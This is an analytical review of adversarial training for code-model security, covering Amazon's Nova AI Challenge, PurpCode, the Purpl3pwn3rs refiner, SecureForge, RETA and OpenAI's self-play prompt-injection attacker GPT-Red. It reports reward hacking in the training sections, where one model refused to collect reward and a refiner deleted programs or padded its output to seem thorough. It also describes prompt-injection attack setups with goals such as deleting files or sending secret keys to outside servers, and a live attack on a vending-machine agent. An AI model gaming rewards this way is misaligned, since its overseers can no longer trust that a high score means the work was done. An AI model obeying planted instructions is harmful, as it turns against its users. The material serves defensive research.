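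PurpCorn-PLAN, the University of Illinois team behind PurpCode, won among the defenders, and PurCL won among the attackers. The runners-up were AlquistCoder from the Czech Technical University and RedTWIZ from NOVA University in Lisbon, according to CMU Portugal's *Team RedTWIZ Wins 2nd Place in Global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. AlquistCoder had placed first in the round before the final, according to its home institute, CIIRC. The change in first place fits the pattern of the earlier tournaments, although the final also used different criteria. PurpCorn-PLAN received $250,000, according to the ACTION Institute, to which two of its members belong.

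### The 2026 edition

For the second edition, Amazon moved from conversations about code to agents that build software. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* asked for coding assistants that can work with a user over several turns to add features to complete web applications and fix their faults. Five teams again built assistants and five built attackers, but the attackers now went after the finished applications instead of talking the assistants into mistakes. Amazon's official rules divide each tournament into two phases:

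1. In the build phase, simulated users ask each assistant to complete set tasks in an existing application. The attacking teams supply harmless users. The defending teams supply malicious ones, which they use against their rivals' assistants.
2. Automated tests check whether the new features work.
3. In the validation phase, the attacker agents search the finished applications for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them.
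4. Automated tests and human evaluators score the vulnerabilities and exploits that the attackers find.

A defending team's rank depends on whether its assistant completes the tasks and whether the applications withstand the attacks. Attacking teams earn credit for the exploits they find and for how well applications work when built with their simulated users. According to Amazon, they are also judged on how human-like those users are. This gives an attacking team less reason to submit a "harmless" user that behaves strangely to cause flaws.

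The new rules address several weaknesses of the first edition. Attackers now score by exploiting flaws, so a minor resource leak earns them little credit. The same application must now be both functional and secure, as in CWEval, whereas in 2025 the utility tests were separate from the attacks. Attacking teams also do some of the utility testing, as Sahai and colleagues recommended.

However, an application can survive exploit-based scoring either because it is secure or because none of the five attackers was good enough to break it. An application's failures may also be harder to turn into training data. If an attacker breaks into an application after an assistant has made many changes to it, the developer first has to find the change that introduced the flaw.

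Amazon also replaced the eight-billion-parameter model. It gave the teams access to Nova Forge, a service for customizing its Nova models, which let them add their own data at different stages of training. Security training could therefore begin earlier than in 2025, when the defenders could only modify a finished model. The ten teams included both 2025 champions, according to NorthWest Quantum Nexus' *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's announcement.

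The schedule was also fuller, with six tournament rounds planned between March and August and a final in September (Fetzer, 2026, *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). That is twice as many rounds as before the 2025 final, which should make the standings less dependent on luck. In the final, the experts would act as both harmless and malicious users and also attack the finished applications by hand. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October. All of these accounts date from before the final, so they describe the plans for the second edition but not who won or how secure the assistants became.

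The rules also limit what other researchers can learn from the competition. Every team has to publish a paper detailed enough for others to replicate its work. But Amazon owns everything the systems generate during the competition, and teams may use that output only to improve their own entries. They need Amazon's approval to publish any of it. A researcher outside the challenge can study the teams' methods but can't easily train a model on the same failures to test whether they are better training data than a fixed attack set.

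## Training experiments with attack-derived data

Two of the defending teams in Amazon's challenge have published detailed accounts of their training. PurpCorn-PLAN trained PurpCode to reason about security before it answers. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes the Purpl3pwn3rs system, in which a second model, the refiner, repairs the first one's code. Both teams used attackers to produce some of their training data, and both ended up with much safer models by their own measures. The attackers' contribution is harder to determine because the teams also changed their training methods and rewards.

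### How PurpCode learns

PurpCode's training has two stages, the first of which is rule learning. Liu and colleagues give a model each prompt along with a procedure for working out what the user wants, a policy on what it may provide, and notes on the weaknesses the prompt tends to bring out. The model writes a safety analysis and then an answer. If the prompt asks for code that loads a configuration file, for example, the model should point out the danger of untrusted input in its analysis and choose the safe loading function. Automatic checks select the good answers, which the model in training learns to imitate. During this training it sees only a short version of the policy, so it has to recall the detailed rules.

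The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of prompts, with several judges. CodeGuru scans the code for flaws, test cases check whether it works, and a language model judges whether a reply helps with an attack or refuses a harmless question. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without the first stage was ineffective because the original model's safety reasoning was not good enough to build on.

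Only prompts whose replies earn different rewards are useful at this stage. An earlier method, DAPO, draws batches until it has enough useful prompts, but it discards any left over. In one test it threw away 6,600 of 43,500 useful prompts. PurpCode instead adjusts the size of each batch according to the last one:

prompts in next batch = useful prompts wanted ÷ share of useful prompts in last batch

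If the developer wants 100 useful prompts and 40% of the last batch was useful, the next batch has 250 prompts. All the useful ones are then used for training. This method made each training step about 12% faster.

### Where PurpCode's prompts came from

Liu and colleagues collected 126,500 safety prompts:

| Prompts | Insecure code | Help with cyberattacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 69,000 | 24,000 | 93,000 |
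| Single-turn attacks | 11,000 | 16,000 | 27,000 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 5,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 |

Nearly three quarters are seed prompts drawn from fixed material. For the seeds about insecure code, Liu and colleagues gathered about 92,000 pieces of code from a vulnerability database, public datasets and a language model told to break particular security rules. Analyzers confirmed flaws in only 7,288 of these, covering 90 CWE types. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, then turned the confirmed examples into 69,000 programming requests likely to lead to similar flaws. The seeds about help with cyberattacks came from public collections of real conversations and of prompts written by experts or language models.

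The other quarter consists of seed prompts that Liu and colleagues altered to make the attack less obvious. Some alterations were templates. Others came from automated search or multi-turn attacks, which used the target's replies to choose the next attempt. The target was Llama-3.3-70B rather than the model being trained, so the search looked for Llama's weaknesses.

Even fewer of the attacks were used in reinforcement learning, which included only single-turn prompts. This stage used 78,000 prompts about insecure code, 8,000 about cyberattacks and 57,000 ordinary coding problems and security questions. At most 19,000 of these 143,000 prompts, or 13%, could have been altered attacks. Liu and colleagues write that they used all the single-turn prompts, but their totals for this stage include only 8,000 of the 40,000 about cyberattacks.

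PurpCode therefore mainly tests training on a large, varied and mostly fixed collection of prompts. Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the altered attacks, so the contribution of those attacks is unknown.

### Rewards that taught the wrong lesson

Both teams found that their models could earn rewards without becoming usefully more secure. PurpCode earned them by writing no code, until Liu and colleagues cut the reward for refusals to 0.8.

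This did not fully remove the incentive to refuse. Secure code received a reward of 1, vulnerable code 0, and a refusal 0.8, so refusing gave a higher average reward whenever the model had less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. The original model was below that level on most security tests. The ordinary coding problems and security questions probably limited this incentive, since the model received no reward for refusing them. The finished model rarely refused harmless requests.

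Naik and colleagues had a similar problem with their refiner, which takes a program written by the main model, lists the vulnerabilities it sees and rewrites the code. At first the refiner earned 1 if CodeGuru found no flaw in the new version, 0 if it did and −1 if there was no valid output, and it quickly learned to delete the whole program.

Naik and colleagues first tried to solve this by rewarding similarity to a known good repair, but a flaw can be fixed in many ways, and the refiner stopped improving. They then had a language model rate each repair from 1 to 5 for thoroughness and for keeping the program's original function. Repairs that passed CodeGuru now earned no reward at the lowest rating and the full reward at the highest.

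The new reward stopped the deletions, but it also led the refiner to write longer and longer plans and programs, which made its work seem thorough. The version the team used in the third tournament often ran out of time. Judging by its published scores, Purpl3pwn3rs was the third-ranked defender that lost so many points to technical breakdowns. The team later added penalties for length.

### Fixed tests and tournament attacks

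Liu and colleagues also trained PurpCode on the 14-billion-parameter model they had used for SafeCoder and ProSec. They tested all three on public benchmarks and on 1,000 recorded conversations from the third tournament.

| Share of replies | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rule learning only | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
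| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Secure code, tournament attacks | 47.9% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| Working and secure code, CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Proper answers to harmless security requests, CyberSecEval | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Secure answers to harmless coding requests, XSCode | 83.9% | 51.1% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |

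SafeCoder and PurpCode are half a point apart on CodeLMSec, but PurpCode leads by 11 points against the tournament attacks. ProSec trails SafeCoder by almost 46 points on CodeLMSec but by only 10 in the tournament conversations. A developer who looked only at CodeLMSec would conclude that SafeCoder was as good as PurpCode and far better than ProSec. SafeCoder's over-refusal, shown in the last two rows, is another reason to doubt that conclusion.

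The untrained model wrote secure code more often against the tournament attacks than on CodeLMSec, so the tournament attacks were not simply harder. But CodeLMSec covers few types of flaw, so a model can get a near-perfect score by learning a small number of repairs or by avoiding risky code. The tournament attackers could choose other flaws and spread a request over several messages.

Part of the gap may also come from the judges. CodeQL checked the CodeLMSec programs, while CodeGuru checked the tournament replies and also supplied PurpCode's rewards. The most common flaws in PurpCode's source material included resource leaks and command injection, which were also the two most frequent findings in the third tournament. Unlike SafeCoder and ProSec, PurpCode was trained to avoid the same kinds of flaws under the same judge. CodeGuru also judged the CyberSecEval replies, where PurpCode led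 the other two by only one or two points, so familiarity with the judge may not explain the whole gap. That smaller lead may also reflect a difference in languages, since CyberSecEval covers many and PurpCode's security training focused on Python.

The attackers had aimed these conversations at an eight-billion-parameter version of PurpCode. Liu and colleagues point out that this should make them harder for PurpCode than for other models. That is plausible, but the 1,000 conversations include those in which the smaller PurpCode resisted the attack, and a larger model with similar training would probably resist many of the same attacks. In the replay, the attackers' messages also no longer responded to what the target wrote, so the recorded tournament was a fixed attack set, though more varied than most.

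PurpCode's score on CWEval rose only from 48% to 52%, probably a difference of one task, even though its CodeLMSec score rose by almost 59 points. Its general programming ability stayed about the same, with slightly better results on one standard test and slightly worse on another. CWEval's Python set is too small to rule out a larger gain, but the analyzers' results alone probably exaggerate how much more secure working software became.

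A larger version, PurpCode-32B, had similar results. Its share of secure code in the tournament conversations rose from 45.8% to 77.6%, compared with 57.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of the time. Rule learning alone made this version overcautious, lowering its share of proper answers to CyberSecEval's 750 harmless security requests from 84.4% to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised that share to 92.7%.

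When Liu and colleagues tested PurpCode-32B on requests for help with cyberattacks, it withstood at least 93.9% of plain requests and single-turn attacks but only 87.8% of attempts by ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood 95.1% of the ActorAttack attempts. They suggest that PurpCode did worse because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts. They could have tested this by adding some of their 6,500 multi-turn attacks to that training.

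### Training on tournament logs

Naik and colleagues trained their main model, which decides whether to help and writes the first version of the code, on attacks from the tournaments. The logs covered a narrow range of attacks, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five new versions of each attacker's message, some on related subjects and others more complex. It then wrote safe replies, with reasoning based on a written policy, for the main model to imitate.

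Training on rewritten messages from the first tournament raised the model's rate of safe replies to replayed tournament attacks from 81.8% to 96.7%. On a separate set of nearly 750 prompts designed to elicit insecure code, the number of vulnerabilities fell by 92%. It fell by more than 98% when training used messages from the second tournament and a policy that also covered secure coding. The model's scores on harmless tasks also rose. These results are encouraging for attack-derived data, but the training replies came from a stronger model with a detailed policy, and the experiments did not test the same treatment on ordinary programming requests for comparison.

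The team's complete system again did less well against live attackers. In two later practice runs and the third tournament, CodeGuru found no vulnerability in 65.5% to 89% of conversations with the system. The near-total reduction in vulnerabilities on an internal test therefore poorly predicted how the system would perform in the next round of attacks.

The logs also became less useful as the model improved. Imitation training on rewritten messages from the third tournament made the model worse on every measure, which Naik and colleagues attribute to overfitting or to the model forgetting earlier skills. They switched to reinforcement learning, but the model already resisted about 90% of the attacks, so nearly 90% of the prompts produced equal rewards and provided no training signal. Even after they selected more of the cases the model had failed, 87.5% of the prompts still produced equal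 rewards. This supports the theoretical argument for an attacker that keeps improving.

Judging by its published scores, Purpl3pwn3rs rose from last place in the first tournament to second place in the next. This fits the idea that weak defenders benefited most from their logs, but the team was also redesigning its system at the time.

### Using failures without retraining

A developer can also use the failures to guide a model without changing it. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with RedCodeAgent, presents a system that stores examples of attacks and vulnerable code and retrieves the three most similar ones for each new case. One language model summarizes them into a few rules, and another uses these rules to decide whether the case is safe. The system can also run a program in a sandbox to check a suspected flaw.

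Most of this knowledge did not come from an attacker agent. An agent produced only the part on malicious requests, by querying a model repeatedly and improving its prompts. For vulnerable code, GPT-4o wrote pairs of secure and insecure programs. A model without safety training wrote the examples of biased requests and prompt injection, following written descriptions of each risk.

The main measure is the F1 score, which counts unsafe cases that the system catches and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms:

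F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

On two tests that mix malicious and harmless requests, BlueCodeAgent scored 1.00 and 0.99 out of 1, while PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 on both. The harmless half of each test consisted of simple programming exercises, which are easy to tell apart from requests for malware, so the scores provide little evidence of how often either system refuses harmless security work.

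Vulnerable code was much harder to detect. On 140 vulnerable and 140 secure programs, GPT-4o scored 0.64 on its own, 0.66 with the rules and 0.68 with the rules and sandbox tests. A system that called every program vulnerable would have scored 0.67. The full system caught seven more vulnerable programs than GPT-4o alone and raised seven fewer false alarms, but it still flagged 109 of the 140 secure programs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose only from 0.75 to 0.77.

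Guo and colleagues also replaced their stored examples with SecEval, an existing set of 2,182 general questions and answers about cybersecurity. The scores on malicious requests remained 1.00 and 0.99, and the score on vulnerable code fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so most of the benefit did not require knowledge from attacks. The exception was prompt injection, where the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80. But the original examples, like the test cases, were built from short stock phrases. On an independent set of prompt injections, BlueCodeAgent scored 0.40, so its knowledge did not transfer well.

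*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses failures to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Unlike the search behind PurpCode's attacks, its search queries the model it is meant to protect. It looks for harmless, ordinary requests that cause that model to fail.

SecureForge first writes realistic programming tasks related to 25 dangerous types of weakness and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The target writes code for each task, and an analyzer called Semgrep identifies the tasks that lead to flaws. SecureForge then repeatedly rewrites these tasks. For each new version, the target writes several programs, which gives an estimate of how often it fails. The search decides whether to move to the new version as follows:

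chance of moving = failure rate of new version ÷ failure rate of current version, up to a maximum of 1

If the target fails on 60% of tries at the current version and 30% at the new one, the search moves to the new version with a probability of one half. It tends to stay near tasks that cause failures but can still pass through easier ones to reach new tasks. This search was up to twice as successful at finding new failing prompts as repeatedly rephrasing the original task. That is good evidence that using a target's results helps to find failures, even when nobody disguises an attack.

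SecureForge then tries different system prompts on the failing tasks. It shows a language model which flaws remained and where, and the model revises the prompt. On new tasks, the best prompts reduced the rate of vulnerable code by up to 48%, with little change in how often the programs passed their tests. They worked better than a general reminder to write secure code or a reminder about the specific weaknesses. They also helped on 203 tasks based on real users' conversations with coding agents, which were not used in the search. The average cost was $150 per model.

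But neither reminder was based on failures. Einstein and colleagues did not optimize a system prompt on an equally large set of simply rephrased tasks, so it is unclear whether the better search also produced a better defense. They used Semgrep to score both the search and the main test, so some of the gain may reflect what Semgrep detects.

### Equal training on different data

The evidence for PurpCode, RedCoder's filter and the training claim in *ASTRA* does not include a comparison of models given equal training on data from different sources. The refiner experiment by Naik and colleagues comes closest.

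The researchers first built training data without an attacker agent. They scanned a million public Python files for flaws and had language models turn the flawed code into programming requests. Their own model answered these requests, CodeGuru identified the vulnerable answers, and stronger models repaired them. This produced 32,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, plus 3,000 secure programs to teach the refiner when to leave code alone.

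Then they trained an attacker to write programs that the refiner would fail to repair. The attacker, based on a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, received a reward when CodeGuru still found a flaw after the refiner's repair. The reward was smaller if the program resembled the attacker's earlier successes or did not contain the requested type of flaw. The refiner did not change during this training. The attacker produced 52,000 different programs that the refiner failed to repair.

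Naik and colleagues trained one refiner on the original data and another on a mix that was about two thirds attacker data. Both started from the same model and trained for 1,000 steps with the same reward. Each step used 32 examples, so each refiner trained on about 32,000. The table shows the share of vulnerable programs repaired by these two refiners and by later versions trained with an added penalty for long code.

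| Programs repaired | Test from original data | Test from attacker data | Tournament logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5% | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| Original data | 89.2% | 59.8% | 88.0% |
| Mix with attacker data | 79.9% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Mix, with length penalty | 96.7% | 97.2% | 86.8% |
| Mix, with length penalty, 1,800 steps | 97.3% | 99.8% | 96.3% |

The tournament logs are the most useful test because other universities' attackers, not the internal one, caused the failures in them. The attacker data reduced the share of unrepaired programs from 12.0% to 4.7%. The test included 400 programs, so this reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the best evidence so far that data from an attacker can make a code model safer than an equal amount of data from a fixed source can.

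However, the same refiner scored nine points lower on the test from the original data. The length penalty then lowered its score on the tournament logs to 86.8%, below that of the refiner trained without attacker data, and the refiner needed 800 more steps to recover. A change in the reward could therefore matter more than the change in data. Naik and colleagues report only one result for each version, so it is also unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

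Most of the refiner's improvement on the tournament logs came from reinforcement learning on the original data, which raised its score from 51.5% to 88.0%. Adding the attacker data raised the score by another seven points. A team with no attacker would do better to start with a well-designed reward.

The attacker's programs were also more complicated, with 84% containing several types of flaw, compared with 56% of the programs in the original data. This may be why the refiner learned more from them, and a fixed procedure can produce complicated examples too. The original pipeline could already specify how many flaws to request, so Naik and colleagues could have matched the two sets for complexity and trained on equal numbers of examples from each.

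## Attackers and defenders trained together

The attacker that Naik and colleagues trained always faced the same refiner. A later version of the refiner repaired 99.8% of the test programs from that attacker, so more data of the same kind would have improved it very little. Self-play addresses this by training the attacker and the defender at the same time, so the attacks get harder as the defender improves. The main published example is GPT-Red, an OpenAI attacker agent that specializes in prompt injection and targets many kinds of AI agents, including coding agents.

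### Why stored attacks lose value

In reinforcement learning, a stored attack is useless once all the replies to it earn the same reward. If a model writes eight replies and resists the attack with probability p on each try, the chance of this is easy to calculate:

chance of learning nothing = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The chance that a model resists an attack in all of eight independent attempts is below 1% if it resists half the time, 43% if it resists 90% of the time, and 92% if it resists 99% of the time. A developer can discard the attacks that the model always resists, but then the collection of attacks keeps shrinking.

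A model or filter may also learn to recognize the stored attacks without becoming much safer against others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing defenses on agents that do office tasks such as banking and travel planning. With Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the most successful fixed attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

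The real gap may be smaller, because He and colleagues didn't run both kinds of attack on the same cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable. Only one of the seven defenses they tested retrained the agent's own model, so the results are better evidence that fixed tests overstate how well a defense works than that training on fixed data produces a weak defense.

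Attackers and defenders adapted to each other more slowly in Amazon's tournaments than they can in self-play, because each side had to wait for the next set of logs before responding. In self-play, both sides can change after every round of a single training run.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to automate attacks on its Atlas browser agent, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). To build GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. They then trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. A round works as follows:

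1. The system chooses a task for the defender, such as a conversation with a set of files, and picks the defender from a pool of models.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker can insert text, usually the result of a tool call, and a harmful goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It then submits one final version, and the system discards the practice attempts.
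4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores the attacker and the defender separately, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The validity check keeps the attacks realistic. An outsider might control part of a web page that an agent reads, but not how the agent's search tool works or the user's standing instructions. Without the check, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out, and the defender would train on them.

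In the prompt-injection environments, the attacker is rewarded if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender is supposed to ignore the planted instructions and finish its user's task. Wallace and colleagues do not give exact formulas, but they describe these rewards as typically asymmetric, so a defender that defeats the attack by abandoning the task has not fully succeeded. PurpCode had an incentive to refuse when it was unsure it could write secure code, and this design removes that kind of incentive.

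GPT-Red also trains on conversations in which a user asks for harmful help. A scoring guide measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, while the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. The system rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible conversations, a restriction similar to ASTRA's. It also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask for it in another form, since the reply would give the user nothing new.

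The pool of defenders is meant to keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

### Environments that involve code

Wallace and colleagues built most of the environments by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. Only some of them involve software work:

| Environment | What the attacker can change | Code, files or commands involved |
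|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Selected local files or one tool result | Local files, remote repositories and coding tools |
| Functions supplied by a developer | One function's output | Depends on the functions |
| Web browsing | The text of one website | Only through the agent's other tools |
| Email, calendars and similar services | One message or entry | Only through the agent's other tools |
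| Screenshots, documents and search results with images | One image or part of a page | Mostly documents and web pages |
| Chats with rules set by a developer | One message | Mostly text tasks, such as keeping a number secret |
| Requests for harmful help | The user's messages | Includes requests for malware |

The harmful goal can involve code even when the user's task does not. An agent that can run commands might read a planted instruction during a web search and then run an untrusted program. Wallace and colleagues do not report how much of GPT-Red's training came from each environment, so it is unclear how much of it involved attacking coding agents.

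None of these environments tests whether a model writes secure code for a well-meaning user. GPT-Red covers planted instructions and malicious requests, but code models most often fail by writing insecure code in response to ordinary requests. Some evidence suggests that joint training helps with that problem too. *Peer Pressure*, a study from Amazon Web Services (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), reports that a code reviewer trained together with an attacker beat supervised fine-tuning by 5.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on clean code) on applications it had not seen.

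### Sequential and independent tries

The laboratory comparisons of RedCoder and RedCodeAgent left it unclear how much an attacker gains from reading the target's replies and how much from having more tries. Wallace and colleagues tested this directly by letting a language model with no special training as an attacker send a fixed number of queries to a defender. In one version every try was independent, and in the other the attacker saw the results of its earlier tries before making the next one.

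More queries helped in both versions, but at the same number of queries, the sequential attacker broke the defender on more tasks, and its lead grew as the number increased. This is more convincing evidence that adapting helps than a comparison between two different attack methods, because both versions used the same attacker and the same number of queries. However, the tasks came from chats with rules set by a developer, not from coding.

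The sequential attacker could also get more information than an outsider normally could. Its tool for querying the defender can return judges' verdicts and the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text, and some of the attacker's advantage may come from this. That matters little to a developer who wants training data and has full access to the model, but it makes the result a less reliable guide to what real attackers can do.

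Training the attacker helped further. On prompt-injection scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. It also tended to use more queries.

A smaller test used a real coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to make it leak data in ten new scenarios. Each made three runs and could move between scenarios, applying what it had learned. They did about equally well on the easy scenarios when they generated the same amount of text. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. The size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain with only ten scenarios, but it appeared in the harder cases, which a developer would most want to find.

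### Comparison with human attackers

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in 2025. According to OpenAI's July announcement, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. The competition's scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the comparison tested whether its skills carried over to new ones.

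The gap is partly due to the number of tries. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the defender, its average success rate was about the same as the humans'. Its rate rose considerably when it had access to the defender, even though it had no training as an attacker. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports that the people and GPT-Red had equal budgets, so the comparison does not prove that GPT-Red is more skilled than a person with the same number of tries. A developer may not care about this, since machine queries are cheap.

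Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In this test, the goals and the places for inserting text were set in advance, so GPT-Red never had to find where an agent might be vulnerable.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation, then used its attack on the real system and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. This shows that attacks developed on a close simulation can succeed against a live agent, though a single case cannot establish how often they do.

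### Defenders trained against different attackers

In the experiment most relevant to training data, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5-series model as defenders against three kinds of attackers. The first was a frozen language model that wrote attacks without querying the defender. The second was also frozen but could query the defender and revise its attacks. The third learned through self-play.

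Wallace and colleagues tested the defenders on direct prompt injections held out of training, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules in a chat. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most resistant. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop one approach, and the attacker then switched to another. As a result, the defender kept facing attacks that it sometimes failed to resist.

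This experiment comes closer to a fair test of training data than most work on code models, because it changed the attacker while starting from the same kind of defender. But it did not involve coding tasks, and it had no defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, because both frozen attackers kept writing new ones. Training the attacker also takes computing power, and Wallace and colleagues do not say how the defenders would compare if the frozen attackers had received the same amount.

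The choice of test attacks may also favor self-play. Of the six groups of attacks in OpenAI's tests for direct prompt injection, four come from trained attackers, one mixes attacks from trained and frozen attackers, and only one comes from people. A defender that had faced a trained attacker would be better prepared for most of these attacks, even though it had never seen the exact examples.

Wallace and colleagues compared attackers and defenders saved at different points in training and found that later attackers were better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it had practiced on and did worse against others. This suggests that an attacker trained against one frozen model may produce data that is too specific to that model.

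### Training the attacker first

He and colleagues nevertheless trained their attacker against a frozen model and got good results. In the first stage of their method, called RETA, the attacker tries to divert the frozen agent, and the system stores every successful attack. The attacker earns a higher reward for approaches its earlier attacks do not cover. In the second stage, the defender trains on the stored attacks. It earns rewards for rejecting the planted task, completing the user's task and explaining how its actions serve the user's task.

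The explanation is meant to make the defense depend less on wording. An attacker can rephrase a planted instruction in many ways without changing the user's request, so the defender checks whether its next action follows from that request rather than whether the text it just read looks like an attack.

He and colleagues then tested RETA against six adaptive attacks. The success rate averaged 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no single attack reached 10%. These averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts, the total if each attack were run on 40 cases. These counts are small, but the test was harder than replaying a fixed list because the attacks' wording could change in response to the defended agent's behavior. RETA also preserved most of the agents' ability to complete their tasks, with or without an attack.

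RETA's two stages are simpler to run than self-play. The developer can inspect the stored attacks, remove bad examples and train several defenders on the same data. Neither side can become too strong for the other to learn anything. But the attacks cannot adapt to what the defender learns in the second stage, so the stored attacks must be varied enough to prepare the defender for new ones.

No experiment has compared RETA with self-play on the same model and budget. RETA's low success rates come from small models and office tasks, and its defender also learned a new way of reasoning, which may account for much of the gain. GPT-Red alone is not enough evidence that joint training is necessary.

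OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against older models and other defenders. According to the July announcement, the company then used the finished attacker to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6, so its production models also did not train in pure self-play. This final step resembles RETA, although GPT-Red had faced a whole pool of defenders.

### Results for GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues held back several kinds of data to test whether what GPT-5.6 learned would apply to attacks it hadn't seen in training. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out of the training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all the attacks on coding agents.

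GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. Training on attacks in other settings therefore gave the model some protection as a coding agent, but many attacks probably still succeeded. The stronger attacks were deliberately hard, so these rates do not describe normal use. Wallace and colleagues note that errors in the labels and rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

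OpenAI's other tests produced higher scores. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, includes two older sets of fixed attacks. An August update added tests with GPT-Red, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, repeats the GPT-Red tests on OpenAI's next flagship model.

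| Share of attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks through email and similar services | 64.9% | 100.0% | Test retired |
| Fixed attacks through search and function calls | 42.3% | 91.0% | Test retired |
| GPT-Red, direct attacks by the user | Not reported | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks through tools | Not reported | 96.23% | 99.79% |

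The progress since GPT-5.1 is large, but it is hard to say how much came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.2 already resisted 97.1% of the fixed attacks through email and similar services. OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker forerunners with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or with GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The models also differ in their other training and in general ability. OpenAI has not reported results for an otherwise identical GPT-5.6 trained without the GPT-Red data, which would have settled the question.

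Some of the evidence connects the gains to the training data. The paper describes a class of direct attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol only about as resistant as its recent predecessors to multi-turn attempts to obtain harmful help, which GPT-Red had trained on less. If GPT-5.6 were simply better in every respect, it should have improved against both kinds of attack.

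The smaller GPT-5.6 models are less capable in general, but they resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks slightly better than Sol did. TechRepublic reports that the attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest.

OpenAI also reports that its tests found no loss in GPT-5.6's general abilities and no increase in refusals of harmless requests after the training, but it published no scores from the refusal tests. Those scores would be especially useful for coding agents, because a project's files often contain legitimate instructions, such as how to run its tests. An agent that resisted attacks by ignoring all such instructions would not be much help.

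Resistance to planted instructions is also only one part of a coding agent's safety, because an agent that ignores them can still delete the wrong files on its own initiative. The same system card reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so.

### How far a developer's own tests can go

OpenAI built GPT-Red, the models it attacked, most of the test scenarios and many of the judges. No outside researcher could have trained an attacker at this scale with such close access to the defenders. But nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse. Several of the most important comparisons also appear only as curves, without exact figures.

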